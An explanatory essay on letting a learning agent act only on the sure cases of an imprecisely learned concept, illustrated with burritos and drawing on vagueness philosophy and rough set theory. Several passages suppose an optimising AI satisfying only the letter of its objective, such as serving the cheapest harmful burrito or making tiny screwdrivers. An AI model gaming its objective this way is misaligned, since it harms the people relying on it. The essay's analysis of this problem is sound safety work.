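# Acting only on the sure cases of an imprecisely learned concept

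## The proposal and the argument for it

In concept learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from labelled examples which things fall under a concept such as "spam", "malignant" or "safe to eat". The examples are few compared with the cases the program will meet later, so it learns the concept imprecisely. Some cases clearly fall under the concept, some clearly do not, and the examples do not settle the rest. A mistake about an unsettled case produces only a wrong label if the program just sorts things, but it can do much more harm if the program is an agent, meaning that it acts on what it has learned.

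One proposal is that such an agent should act only on the sure cases and hold back, or ask a person, on all others. Careful cooks already follow a rule like this, which *Home-Canned Foods*, an advice page from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives as "If in doubt, throw it out!" In AI safety, the proposal appears in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. They were concerned that a system pursuing an objective might find some strange case that satisfies only the letter of it. As one remedy, they suggest giving the system a "conservative concept", which could consist of only the unambiguously positive instances.

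### An agent that makes a burrito

The usual example comes from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, where an AI system sees five burritos and five other things and then has to make a burrito that people can safely eat. A simplified version with numbers will introduce the vocabulary. Suppose the agent makes its burrito from one of twenty tubs of cooked filling, and can find out only how many whole hours each tub has stood at room temperature. There is one tub for each number of hours from 0 to 19. The agent has already seen ten labeled burritos. The fillings of the five edible ones had stood for 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 hours, and those of the five inedible ones for 9, 12, 20, 24 and 30.

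*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) defines a *concept* as a rule that splits a universe of objects into positive and negative instances. Suppose the true rule is that a filling stays edible for up to 4 hours. The agent does not know this rule. It has *hypotheses*, which are candidate rules for which cases fall under the concept. If it considers only rules of the form "edible for up to *t* hours", with *t* a whole number, the ten examples eliminate every *t* below 2 and every *t* above 8, leaving seven hypotheses. An agent that had to choose one might well take the middle one, 5 hours, and serve the tub that has stood for 5 hours. That would be a *false positive*, a case that the agent treats as falling under the concept when it does not.

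A more cautious agent keeps all seven hypotheses and looks at where they agree. All seven include the tubs at 0, 1 and 2 hours. These three tubs make up the *certain region*, the set of cases that a method marks as surely falling under the concept, and on which the agent may act. The hypotheses disagree about the six tubs from 3 to 8 hours, which make up the *boundary region*, the cases that the method can neither include nor exclude with certainty. The other eleven tubs surely fall outside the concept.

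*Abstention* means declining to act or to classify, whether by stopping, deferring to someone else or asking a human. The *action rate* is the share of cases on which the agent does not abstain, here 3 tubs out of 20, or 15%. A program that only had to sort the tubs could also give a confident "no" on the eleven bad ones, so its action rate would be 14 out of 20, or 70%. Action rates for sorting and for acting therefore can't be compared directly. Because the agent is cautious, it also leaves alone the tubs at 3 and 4 hours, which are perfectly good.

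Field guides draw the region by expert judgement rather than by agreement among hypotheses. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a widely used data set of 8,124 mushroom descriptions, is based on a guide that sorts 23 species into definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and of unknown edibility and not recommended. The data set merges the unknown species with the poisonous ones. This makes no difference to someone deciding what to eat, who would avoid both groups, but it loses the information about which mushrooms would be worth showing to an expert.

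### Four reasons why a case can be unsure

The reason a case is unsure may not matter to an agent that has to decide at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it matters a good deal when the agent can refuse, delay, or take steps to find out more. There are four possible reasons, and what would make the case sure depends on which one applies.

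The concept may be vague. In May 2024 a judge in Indiana concluded, in a zoning dispute, that tacos and burritos are sandwiches, as the Library of Congress recounts in *As a Matter of Law, Is a Taco a Sandwich?* (2024). A Massachusetts judge had ruled the opposite in 2006, according to the ABA Journal, in a case that the bakery chain Panera Bread brought over a shopping-centre lease for a rival restaurant. Both judges knew what goes into a burrito, but they disagreed about what counts as a sandwich. "Edible" is somewhat vague too: a burrito that is three days old, harmless and very dry is edible to some people and not to others. If competent people label the examples differently, more examples do not settle such a case, and somebody has to decide where to draw the line, at least for the purpose at hand.

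The available features may not distinguish one case from another. The CDC warns that nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin that causes botulism, and that even a small taste of food containing it can be deadly. If two tubs are both at 2 hours and only one contains the toxin, an agent that records only hours has to treat them alike, however sharp the line between toxic and harmless may be. A laboratory test would help the agent tell them apart, but more labelled tubs would not.

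Several hypotheses may fit the data. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known parable in which the US army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, and the researchers find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so "Soviet" and "brightly lit" fitted the photographs equally well. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to tell types of bug apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, because the slides for each type were made on a different day. In the tank example, one correctly labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would eliminate the brightness hypothesis.

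The outcome may be partly a matter of chance. Suppose a certain filling makes one eater in fifty ill, and no measurement beforehand can identify which one. An agent could know this figure exactly and still be unable to tell whether the next customer will fall ill. It has nothing left to learn, so its designer has to choose a level of risk below which a case counts as sure.

The last two reasons are easy to confuse in practice. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) separates them with the example of an unfamiliar coin that you have flipped a few times. You do not know whether the coin is fair, and you do not know how the next flip will land. A thousand more flips would nearly remove the first uncertainty but leave the second unchanged. A single probability does not show the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a learner that averages over its hypotheses assigns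 heads a probability of one half both when it knows the coin is fair and when it considers every possible bias equally likely.

The technical literature calls uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. Which kind an uncertainty is depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the learner has only one feature, so that cases in the overlap look random, but separate completely when a second feature is added. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had been treated as irreducible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the distinction is a decision about where to stop refining a model, and not a property of the world. So a toxin that turns up in one tub in ten thousand is chance to an agent that knows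 only the hours, and a missing feature to someone with a test kit. But with more features there are more rules to choose between, and the agent needs more examples to narrow them down. Vagueness fits neither category well, since both assume that the case has a right answer. It is closer to what *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls *ontological* uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the categories and variables are adequate.

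### The four premises

The argument for confining an agent to the certain region has four premises.

1. The certain region holds no false positives, or very few.
2. The region is large enough for the task.
3. The agent's choosing among the members of the region does not spoil premise 1.
4. Abstaining is itself safe.

If all four hold, an agent that acts only inside the region and abstains everywhere else is both safe and useful.

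Without premise 1, "sure" is only a label that a method attaches to some cases. The agent would act with full confidence on every case the method passed, including any bad tubs, and nobody would think to check those cases because the method had passed them.

Premise 2 is needed because premise 1 is trivially easy to satisfy. Rivest and Sloan describe a learning program that looks at no examples and returns "I don't know" for every case, so it never errs but is useless. Taylor and colleagues describe a less extreme system that learns "screwdriver" from 10,000 examples so narrowly that it accepts only those 10,000 objects, and therefore cannot make a new one. How many cases the agent must be sure of depends on how the cases arrive. An agent that may pick any tub it likes can do its job with three good tubs out of twenty. If customers each bring a tub drawn from the same twenty, the same agent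 turns away 17 customers in 20.

This freedom to pick is also the reason for premise 3. Suppose the certain region contains 1,000 burritos that the agent could make, and ten of them are harmful. An agent that picks at random serves a harmful one 1% of the time. But if the agent looks for the cheapest burrito, and the ten harmful ones are cheapest because they use meat that the supplier could not sell, it serves a harmful burrito every time, although the region has not changed. Taylor and colleagues worry that a system might similarly make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper and easier to produce. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* treats the same difficulty mathematically for agents that learn what to value from examples. A learned measure of value can have a low error on the data and still lead to behaviour far worse than the best available, mainly because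 optimising moves the agent away from the kind of case that the data contained.

Premise 4 covers everything outside the region. The first three premises concern what happens when the agent acts, but an agent with an action rate of 15% holds back most of the time, and that has consequences too. Throwing out a doubtful jar costs only the price of the jar, but stopping halfway through a recipe with the gas on can be dangerous. Agents do run into doubts partway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents built on language models, includes tasks in which the reason not to act appears only after the work has begun.

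### Every case, or the average case

"No false positives, or very few" could mean either of two guarantees. Let *C* be the set of cases that truly fall under the concept, *R* the certain region, and *D* a stated probability distribution over cases. The stronger, *pointwise guarantee* is that every case in *R* is also in *C*. The weaker, *average guarantee* limits the error rate over cases drawn from *D*. If such a case lands in *R*, the probability that it lies outside *C* is at most some small number ε.

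Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the difference with the example of a patient who has had a medical test. She wants to know how far to trust her own result. She can't learn that from the test's reliability over all patients, because a test can be right for 99 people in 100 and still be wrong for nearly everyone with her rare condition.

Rivest and Sloan describe a program that learns from examples who counts as a taxpayer's dependent for income tax. The standard definition of successful learning requires only that the learned rule probably be right about most cases, so the program may misjudge a rare one, such as an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. Rivest and Sloan require a learner to be *reliable*, meaning that the program it produces says "yes" only to positive instances and "no" only to negative ones, however rare the instance. The program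 can answer "I don't know" about the great-great-great-granddaughter. They also require the learner to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability its program answers "I don't know" on only a small fraction of cases.

When the outcome depends on chance or the labels are noisy, nobody can guarantee zero error, but a pointwise guarantee can still limit the risk in each case. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) requires a learner to be accurate to within ε every time it answers, and allows a probability of at most δ that it breaks this requirement at any point in a run. δ therefore limits the probability that a run contains any inaccurate answer, not the proportion of answers that are inaccurate.

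Good average performance is enough when a single error does little harm, as when a canteen occasionally serves a stale burrito. Taylor and colleagues are concerned with systems in which a small mistake could be catastrophic, and they look for guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." The essay *reliable prediction*, which discusses when a learner should decline to predict, rejects most of the usual statistical bounds for high-stakes settings for the same reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that training a system for good average performance can leave the probability of rare and very harmful events largely uncontrolled.

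Premise 3 also affects the two guarantees differently. If *R* lies inside *C*, every member of *R* is good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks or why, provided that the guarantee covers everything the agent could make. An average guarantee holds for cases drawn from *D*, and an agent looking for the cheapest burrito no longer draws its cases from *D*. To address this, Li and colleagues let an adversary select the cases in their definition. A learner that meets their requirement therefore meets it under any distribution, including one shaped by its own behaviour, as long as the true rule is among its initial hypotheses.

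## Vague concepts and whether any cases are sure

A pointwise guarantee compares the certain region with *C*, the set of cases that truly fall under the concept. The rule "edible for up to 4 hours" has such a set, since every tub is in it or out of it. Most words people would use to instruct an agent are less precise. Suppose the burrito agent must serve only *fresh* burritos. A burrito that finished cooking a minute ago is fresh and one from last week is not, but nobody can name the minute at which a burrito stops being fresh. If there is no such minute, *C* has no exact boundary, and premise 1, that the certain region holds no false positives, becomes hard even to state.

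### Borderline cases, ignorance and ambiguity

A concept is *vague* if it has *borderline cases*, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not obese just by looking. If his body mass index would settle the matter, he is only a *relative* borderline case. He is an *absolute* one if no possible method of inquiry could settle it. An agent can therefore resolve some relative cases by taking a measurement, but not absolute ones. The two are easy to confuse. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but the question "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds unanswerable, so an agent might wrongly blame vagueness and stop investigating.

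Absolute borderline cases feel different from ordinary ignorance. Dorr, in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions that people decline to answer. They decline to say whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy because they lack information. But even someone who knew all the relevant facts would decline to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full".

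Ambiguity is different again, because an ambiguous word has more than one meaning. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) illustrates how it differs from vagueness with invented words for numbers. Suppose a number is "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13, and the definition stops there. The word is vague because its meaning leaves 13, 14 and 15 open. A word with two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", is ambiguous, and the definitions differ only on whether 15 is included.

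An agent that asks a person for help gets different kinds of answers depending on why it is unsure. A customer who orders a "hot" burrito can say whether she means spicy or heated, and a cook can say when the filling came off the stove. But if the agent asks whether a borderline burrito is fresh, the person answering has to decide where to draw the line.

### The sorites argument

The *sorites* argument, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides in the 4th century BC, seems to show that a vague concept applies to everything. For "fresh" it goes like this:

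1. A burrito is fresh 0 minutes after cooking.
2. For every number *n*, if a burrito is fresh *n* minutes after cooking, it is fresh *n* + 1 minutes after cooking.
3. Therefore a burrito is fresh 10,080 minutes after cooking, which is a week.

Nobody would deny the first premise. The second looks true because one minute makes no difference anybody could taste, and so small a difference doesn't seem to affect whether a vague word applies. Applying the second premise 10,080 times gives the conclusion, which is false. The obvious remedy is to reject the second premise, but in classical logic, if that premise is false, there must be some *n* such that a burrito is fresh at *n* minutes and not fresh at *n* + 1. That would be a sharp boundary, which "fresh" seems to lack.

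The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes a version known as the *forced march*, in which a speaker classifies the cases one at a time. She must either stop saying "fresh" at some particular minute or end by calling a week-old burrito fresh. An agent that may abstain can stop saying "fresh" earlier, and abstain for a while before it says "not fresh", but it still has to stop saying "fresh" at some particular minute.

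### What "surely fresh" means on three accounts

A few philosophers have accepted that words like "heap" apply to nothing, which would mean such concepts have no sure cases. Most look for a flaw in the sorites argument instead, and where they find it affects what it means for a case to be sure. Suppose a burrito is plainly fresh for the first 60 minutes and plainly not fresh after 240.

*Supervaluationists* such as Fine hold that a vague word has an unfinished meaning, which people could complete, or sharpen, in many acceptable ways. "Fresh" could mean "at most 60 minutes old", "at most 240 minutes old", or anything between. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. A burrito is surely fresh if it is fresh on every acceptable sharpening, which means for up to 60 minutes. The second premise of the sorites is false,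 because every sharpening has a last fresh minute. But that minute differs from one sharpening to another, so it is not true of any particular minute that it is the last fresh one. Critics find it odd that "there is a last fresh minute" can be true when no particular minute makes it true.

This resembles the region where all seven hypotheses about the tubs agreed, except that one of those hypotheses was right. The sharpenings of "fresh" are all equally good, so no number of correctly labelled burritos would reduce them to one.

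*Epistemicists* hold that the sharp boundary exists but that we cannot find out where it is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson maintains that there is one grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap. On this account, *C* is an ordinary set, the second premise is false, and a burrito is surely fresh if somebody can know that it is. Wright (1995) points out in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must explain both why anyone should believe in these boundaries and why we cannot locate them.

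Williamson answers the second with the idea of a *margin for error*. Suppose the boundary of "fresh" lies at 130 minutes. Somebody who calls a burrito fresh at 129 minutes is right only by luck, because the boundary depends on how people use the word, and slightly different usage would have put it at 128. Being right by luck is not knowledge. So a person can know that a burrito is fresh at *n* minutes only if burritos stay fresh a little beyond *n*, which means that the knowable cases stop short of the boundary. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the principle fails where the relevant quantity could not easily have been different. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, ignorance, and margins for error*, argue that epistemicists have not justified the claim that such boundaries exist. Even supporters of epistemicism admit that it is hard to believe.

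On *degree theories*, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. "This burrito is fresh" might have degree 1 up to 60 minutes and then lose 1/180 each minute until it reaches 0 at 240. On the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's standard rule, if the second half of a conditional is less true than the first, the conditional's degree is 1 minus the difference. Each step of the sorites between 60 and 240 minutes then has a degree of 179/180, or about 0.994. The second premise is tempting because every step is very nearly true, but the small losses add up.

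The natural meaning of "surely fresh" here is fresh to degree 1. A designer might settle for 0.95, which would extend the certain region from 60 minutes to 69, but would first have to explain where the numbers come from. Fine raises a further difficulty. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are each half true. Many degree theorists give "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, which makes "it is pink and red" half true as well, though it ought to be false because nothing can be both. Supervaluationists count it as false, since no sharpening puts the blob in both categories.

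### Hart's park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concludes that a general word must have a core of standard instances that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use it to communicate. Around this core he places a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where neither the facts nor logic dictates an answer and somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. An agent can abstain and leave that decision to someone else, which a judge cannot do once the case comes to court.

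Hart also describes a bad way of finding the core. A judge thinks of a standard vehicle, notices that it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and treats these features as necessary and sufficient in every context. The rule then bans a child's electric car but allows bicycles. The judge describes the standard case correctly but doesn't ask what the rule is for.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, doubted that even the core was secure. His counterexample was a military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) describes how Fuller used this example to try to show that the wording of a rule never settles a case by itself. Hart can reply that the truck is still clearly a vehicle, and that the dispute is over whether to apply the rule to it. If so, "vehicle"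 keeps its core, but an agent that relied on the core could still do something that the people who wrote the rule never wanted. The cases the agent treats as sure have to fall within the concept those people care about, which may not be the one their word expresses.

### Whether "surely" is vague too

The 60-minute cutoff for "surely fresh" was chosen for convenience. Just as one extra minute doesn't seem to stop a burrito from being fresh, it doesn't seem to stop it from being surely fresh, so the sorites works equally well for both. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*, meaning that there are borderline cases of being a borderline case. For example, twilight lies between day and night, but it is unclear when twilight begins.

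Vagueness raises an objection to premise 1. If the certain region is the set of surely fresh burritos, and "surely fresh" is vague, the region has no sharp edge for a method to find. Formal models can hide this problem. In *Distinguishing Vagueness from Ambiguity in Rough Set Approximations*, Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński represent a vague concept by two separate sets, the objects that surely belong and those that surely do not. They then shrink each set to its lower approximation, which leaves out any object that the recorded features cannot distinguish from one outside the set. The model is workable, but it has two sharp boundaries instead of one.

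None of the three accounts avoids the difficulty. For supervaluationists, it may be unclear which sharpenings are acceptable. Degree theorists have to say where degree 1 ends. Williamson says his explanation predicts the difficulty, because a person's knowledge of what she knows is itself inexact (*Précis of 'Vagueness'*, 1997). Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists, partly because ordinary speakers never talk about "borderline borderline" cases. Its defenders reply that speakers also avoid repeating "know", because the repetition is confusing, even though it is meaningful.

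### Staying well inside

The agent does not need to find the exact set of clear cases, which the objection shows it cannot do. Premise 1 requires only that the cases it acts on lie inside that set. For example, the agent could serve only burritos up to 30 minutes old. This limit is sharp and somewhat arbitrary, but this does no harm because burritos just on either side of it are fresh. Similarly, Fine says that even if the higher-order vagueness of "small", as applied to numbers, never ends, people can still replace the term with something perfectly precise.

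Fine also considers moving inwards more systematically, by replacing "fresh" with "definitely fresh", then with "definitely definitely fresh", and so on until no vagueness remains. He objects that the process may never end, that we may be unable to say where it ends, and that we stop understanding the words after two or three repetitions. The process also loses information. The blob is definitely either pink or red, but neither definitely pink nor definitely red, so an agent that sorted only definite cases would leave it unsorted.

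A plain limit such as 30 minutes avoids these faults, but someone still has to know that it lies inside the boundary. On Williamson's account, knowing this requires a margin. Suppose again that the boundary is at 130 minutes, and that the margin is 10 minutes. Then nobody can know that a burrito is fresh beyond 120 minutes. Knowing that one knows it requires a second margin, which lowers the limit to 110, and each further level of assurance lowers it by another 10. After 13 levels, only a burrito straight off the stove qualifies, and after 14, none does. A designer who demanded assurance about every assurance would therefore satisfy premise 1 by giving up premise 2, that the region is large enough for the task.

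There are two reasons not to go that far. First, if the burrito is fresh, the customer does not get a stale one, whether or not anyone knows that anyone knows it is fresh. Second, the repeated subtraction is disputed. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that a margin describes what a person learns from a single inexact observation and does not limit everything she knows.

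The width of the first margin is harder to set. The 10 minutes, like the 130, were invented. On Williamson's view, the real figures depend on how people use "fresh", in a way that nobody can work out. Supervaluationism and degree theories do not supply a figure either. So the designer has to choose the width on other grounds, chiefly how bad a mistake would be and how many cases the task requires. A 30-minute limit would hardly affect a stall that sells each burrito within ten minutes of cooking it, but it would leave a caterer who cooks two hours ahead with nothing to serve.

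Minutes also make the problem look easier than it usually is, because on a single scale anyone can see which direction is safer. "Vehicle" has no such scale, and Fine doubts that degrees of truth make much sense for words like "chair" and "game", which depend on many features at once. A designer could keep the agent close to standard examples, but would have to choose which features to use to measure closeness. Fuller's truck may match a standard truck in every mechanical respect and differ only in why people put it there. A margin protects the agent only along the dimensions the designer chose to measure. Higher-order vagueness therefore does not refute premise 1, but for many concepts the premise will depend on a person's judgement about what to measure and how wide to make the margin.

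### What disagreement among labellers shows

An obvious way to inform that judgement is to ask many people to label the same cases and see where they agree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes borderline cases as ones that prompt competing verdicts. If competent, careful people with the same information use the word in the same sense and still label a case differently, the case is probably not clear. Disagreement is much weaker evidence without those conditions, because one labeller may have tasted the burrito while the other only saw a photograph, or one may have pressed the wrong key.

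Agreement among labellers is weaker evidence that a case is clear than it looks, especially in a small panel. The encyclopedia models "tall", for men, with a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm then counts as tall for about 84% of thresholds, and ten labellers with independent thresholds would all call him tall about 18% of the time. At 190 cm, all ten would agree about 79% of the time. The share of thresholds that count a man as tall approaches 100% as height increases but never reaches it, so the designer again has to choose how close to 100% is enough. In supervaluationist terms, a panel tries only some of the acceptable sharpenings. If each labeller uses one of them consistently, the panel will agree on all the clear cases and usually on some unclear ones too.

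Labellers can also agree because they saw the cases in the same order. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who judge a series of colours from blue to green, and then go back, will call some patches green that they had just called blue. She and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who all label burritos from newest to oldest might therefore all accept some that they would reject on the way back. Varying the order would help, as would letting people answer "unclear", since a forced choice hides their hesitation. But some people don't hesitate. Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

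A majority among labellers doesn't show that the minority made a mistake. On Raffman's theory, a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within a single context. Going down a list of ages from 60 to 20, one competent speaker may stop calling ballerinas "old" at 33 and another at 32. A designer who keeps only the majority label turns an arbitrary choice into a rule and discards the evidence that the case was borderline. Keeping all the labels preserves that evidence, but it can't reveal a difference that none of the labellers could notice, such as botulism toxin.

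## Rough sets: certainty relative to what can be told apart

An agent cannot allow for a difference that its records leave out, just as labellers cannot report one they do not notice. *Rough set theory*, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak proposed in 1982, starts from this limit. It groups objects whose recorded features are identical, and counts a case as sure only if every object in its group falls under the concept.

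### Ten dishes in three blocks

The theory works on an *information table*. In *Rough Sets and Conflict Analysis*, Pawlak and Skowron (2006) define this as a finite set *U* of objects, called the *universe*, and a finite set of *attributes*. Each attribute *a* gives every object *x* a value *a*(*x*). Suppose a canteen has ten leftover dishes and has recorded two attributes for each, the filling and the storage place. A laboratory has then tested all ten.

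| Dishes | Filling | Kept | Edible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | beans | in the fridge | all five |
| 6, 7, 8 | chicken | in the fridge | 6 and 7, but not 8 |
| 9, 10 | chicken | on the counter | neither |

Two objects *x* and *y* are *indiscernible* if *a*(*x*) = *a*(*y*) for every attribute *a*. This relation divides the universe into separate *blocks*, here three of them, and [*x*] stands for the block that contains *x*. So [6] is {6, 7, 8}. Let *C* be the set of edible dishes, 1 to 7. Pawlak's theory then defines the following:

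- The *lower approximation* of *C* is {*x* ∈ *U* : [*x*] ⊆ *C*}, all the blocks that lie wholly inside the concept.
- The *upper approximation* of *C* is {*x* ∈ *U* : [*x*] ∩ *C* ≠ ∅}, all the blocks with at least one member in the concept.
- The *boundary region* is the upper approximation minus the lower.
- The *accuracy* is the number of objects in the lower approximation divided by the number in the upper.

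The lower approximation, or certain region, contains the five bean dishes. The upper approximation adds dishes 6, 7 and 8, for a total of eight, so the accuracy is 5/8. Dishes 6 and 7 are good, but neither attribute distinguishes them from dish 8, so all three are in the boundary region.

Accuracy in this sense is 1 when the boundary is empty and 0 when no member of the concept is sure. It is not the proportion of correct answers. Other ratios are more useful to an agent's designer. One is the action rate, which is 5 dishes out of 10. Greco and colleagues divide the lower approximation by the size of the concept, which gives 5/7, the share of the good food that the agent can use. Pawlak and Skowron also count the sure negatives in one measure, which gives 7/10, the action rate of a program that only sorts dishes. If every block with an edible dish also contained a bad one, the agent might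 still know of some dishes to avoid, but it would have none to serve.

Pawlak and Skowron present rough sets as an approach to vagueness and call any concept with a non-empty boundary vague. Philosophers use the word differently. "Edible" is sharp in this example, since the laboratory has classified every dish as edible or inedible. The boundary exists because the attributes are coarse, and adding another attribute can remove it.

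### Adding attributes

Suppose the canteen also records each dish's age, and dish 8 is nine days old while the others are one day old. The mixed block then splits into {6, 7}, both edible, and {8}, which is not. The lower approximation grows from five dishes to seven, the upper shrinks from eight to seven, and the accuracy rises to 1.

On a fixed table, an extra attribute can never shrink the lower approximation, because it can split blocks but not merge them, and any part of an all-edible block is also all edible.

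For the same reason, high accuracy is easy to get. If the canteen added a serial number as an attribute, each dish would have its own block and the accuracy would be 1. But the rule "dish number 4 is edible" doesn't help with the next dish. The learner that accepted only the 10,000 screwdrivers in its training data had the same fault.

Exact measurements act much like serial numbers. If the canteen records the minutes since cooking, hardly any two dishes share a block. One dish may be bad after an hour and another fine after three, and both count as sure cases under the definitions. Greco and colleagues describe a variant for attributes whose values run from worse to better. In this variant, a dish is surely edible only if every dish that is at least as good on all the attributes is also edible. The three-hour dish fails this test because the one-hour dish is fresher but inedible. A designer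 can tell from this conflict that something besides time matters.

To avoid needless detail, rough set researchers look for a *reduct*, a set of attributes that preserves all the sure classifications but would lose some if any attribute were removed. A table can have several reducts. Pawlak, Wong and Ziarko (1988), in *Rough sets*, describe eight cars by size, engine and colour, and ask which attributes determine top speed. All three together determine it for four of the cars. The other four are two medium-sized silver diesels with different top speeds and two white compact petrol cars whose top speeds also differ. Size and engine alone determine top speed for the same four cars as all three attributes, and so do size and colour.

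Nothing in the table favours either pair, but the choice can change how a new car is classified. By size and colour, a medium-sized black diesel matches one car in the table, which has a medium top speed, so the new car surely has one too. By size and engine, it matches the two diesels that differ in top speed, so it belongs in the boundary. An agent's certainty about a new case can therefore depend on which of two equally good descriptions its designer kept.

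### What the proof assumes

Every member of the lower approximation falls under the concept. If *x* is in the lower approximation, then [*x*] ⊆ *C* by definition. Since *x* has the same attribute values as itself, *x* is in [*x*] and therefore in *C*.

This guarantee is pointwise, so it holds however the agent chooses among dishes 1 to 5. But the proof assumes a fixed universe in which every object has a correct label. To establish that [3] ⊆ *C*, somebody has to check the label of every dish in the block, including dish 3.

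An agent that has the label of dish 3 can look it up and serve the dish without knowing about the rest of the block. It can do the same with dishes 6 and 7, which the lower approximation leaves out. On a fully labelled table, then, an agent that keeps to the lower approximation misses two good dishes and gains nothing. The lower approximation does add a description, "beans kept in the fridge", which the agent can apply to dishes that nobody has tested, but the proof does not cover those dishes.

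### The eleventh dish

Suppose the eleventh dish is beans from the fridge. It matches dishes 1 to 5 on both attributes, so the agent serves it. But the beans came from a badly sterilised jar and contain botulism toxin, and the table has no column for that. The theorem about the first ten dishes is still true, because "surely edible" meant only that all the tested dishes with this description were edible.

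If the canteen adds the eleventh dish to the table with its correct label, the bean block contains five edible dishes and one poisonous one, so all six are in the boundary. No other block is all edible on the original two attributes, so the lower approximation falls from five dishes to none, and the accuracy from 5/8 to 0. Adding a single object can therefore empty the lower approximation, although adding an attribute can never shrink it.

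A column for how the canteen sterilised its jars would make the five good dishes sure cases again, if someone thought of adding it and the information existed. Pawlak's rule therefore makes the agent too confident until it encounters a bad jar, and then stops it from serving beans at all, even if only one jar in ten thousand is bad.

### From a sample to unseen cases

Pawlak and his colleague Andrzej Skowron did not expect learners to have complete tables. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rough sets*, distinguish the sample *U*, for which labels exist, from a larger universe *U*∞, which also contains the cases still to come. The learner sees only the part of the concept that lies inside the sample, and extends its approximation to the rest in four steps:

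1. It turns the description of each sample object into a pattern, such as "beans, in the fridge".
2. It searches for more general patterns, such as "beans", because full descriptions match very few new objects.
3. It measures what share of the sample objects matching a pattern fall under the concept, and uses this to estimate the share in *U*∞.
4. It collects the patterns that match a new object and resolves any conflict between them, for instance by a vote.

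The third step adds the inductive assumption that patterns hold outside the sample roughly as they do inside it. Banerjee, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Rough Set Theory* that a program can compute which objects a formula covers inside the sample but can only estimate this outside it, and they warn that such generalisation carries a risk.

The risk depends on how the sample was drawn and how large it is. Suppose the five bean dishes were a random draw from all the refrigerated bean dishes the canteen will ever have. Even if 10% of those dishes were bad, five random ones would all be good 59% of the time, so five clean dishes are weak evidence. If 1% were bad, a tester would need 299 clean dishes in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Even a long run supports only a claim about the rate of bad dishes, so the learner has exchanged a guarantee about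 each dish for one about the average. If the sample was not random, for example because the canteen sent only its newest jars to the laboratory, even the claim about the rate has no support.

Banerjee and colleagues also describe how the vote works. Each rule has a strength, which depends on factors such as how many sample objects support it. Let *w*₁ be the total strength of the matching rules that vote for membership, and *w*₀ that of those that vote against. The user sets two thresholds, a minimum weight *ω* and a winning margin *θ*. A new object belongs to the induced lower approximation if *w*₁ > *ω* and *w*₁ − *w*₀ ≥ *θ*.

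Suppose *ω* is 0.3 and *θ* is 0.4. A dish with a weight of 0.6 for and 0.1 against enters the lower approximation, although at least one rule counted against it. A dish with 0.5 for and 0.3 against has a margin of only 0.2. Its degree of membership is (*θ* + *w*₁ − *w*₀)/2*θ*, which is 0.75, so it goes into the boundary. A squid dish that matches no rule has no defined degree and also goes into the boundary. Putting unmatched dishes there suits a cautious agent, because it makes the agent hold back from unfamiliar things, but it would not have stopped the agent from serving the eleventh dish, which looked entirely familiar.

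The lower approximation of a sample is thus a fact about the table, whereas the induced one is a prediction that depends on the rules, their strengths and the user's thresholds. Pawlak and Skowron conclude that no fixed approximation from a sample is good enough for a vague concept, and the model has to keep adapting as conditions change. As the model adapts, an agent using it could have to abstain from serving a dish identical to one it served the day before.

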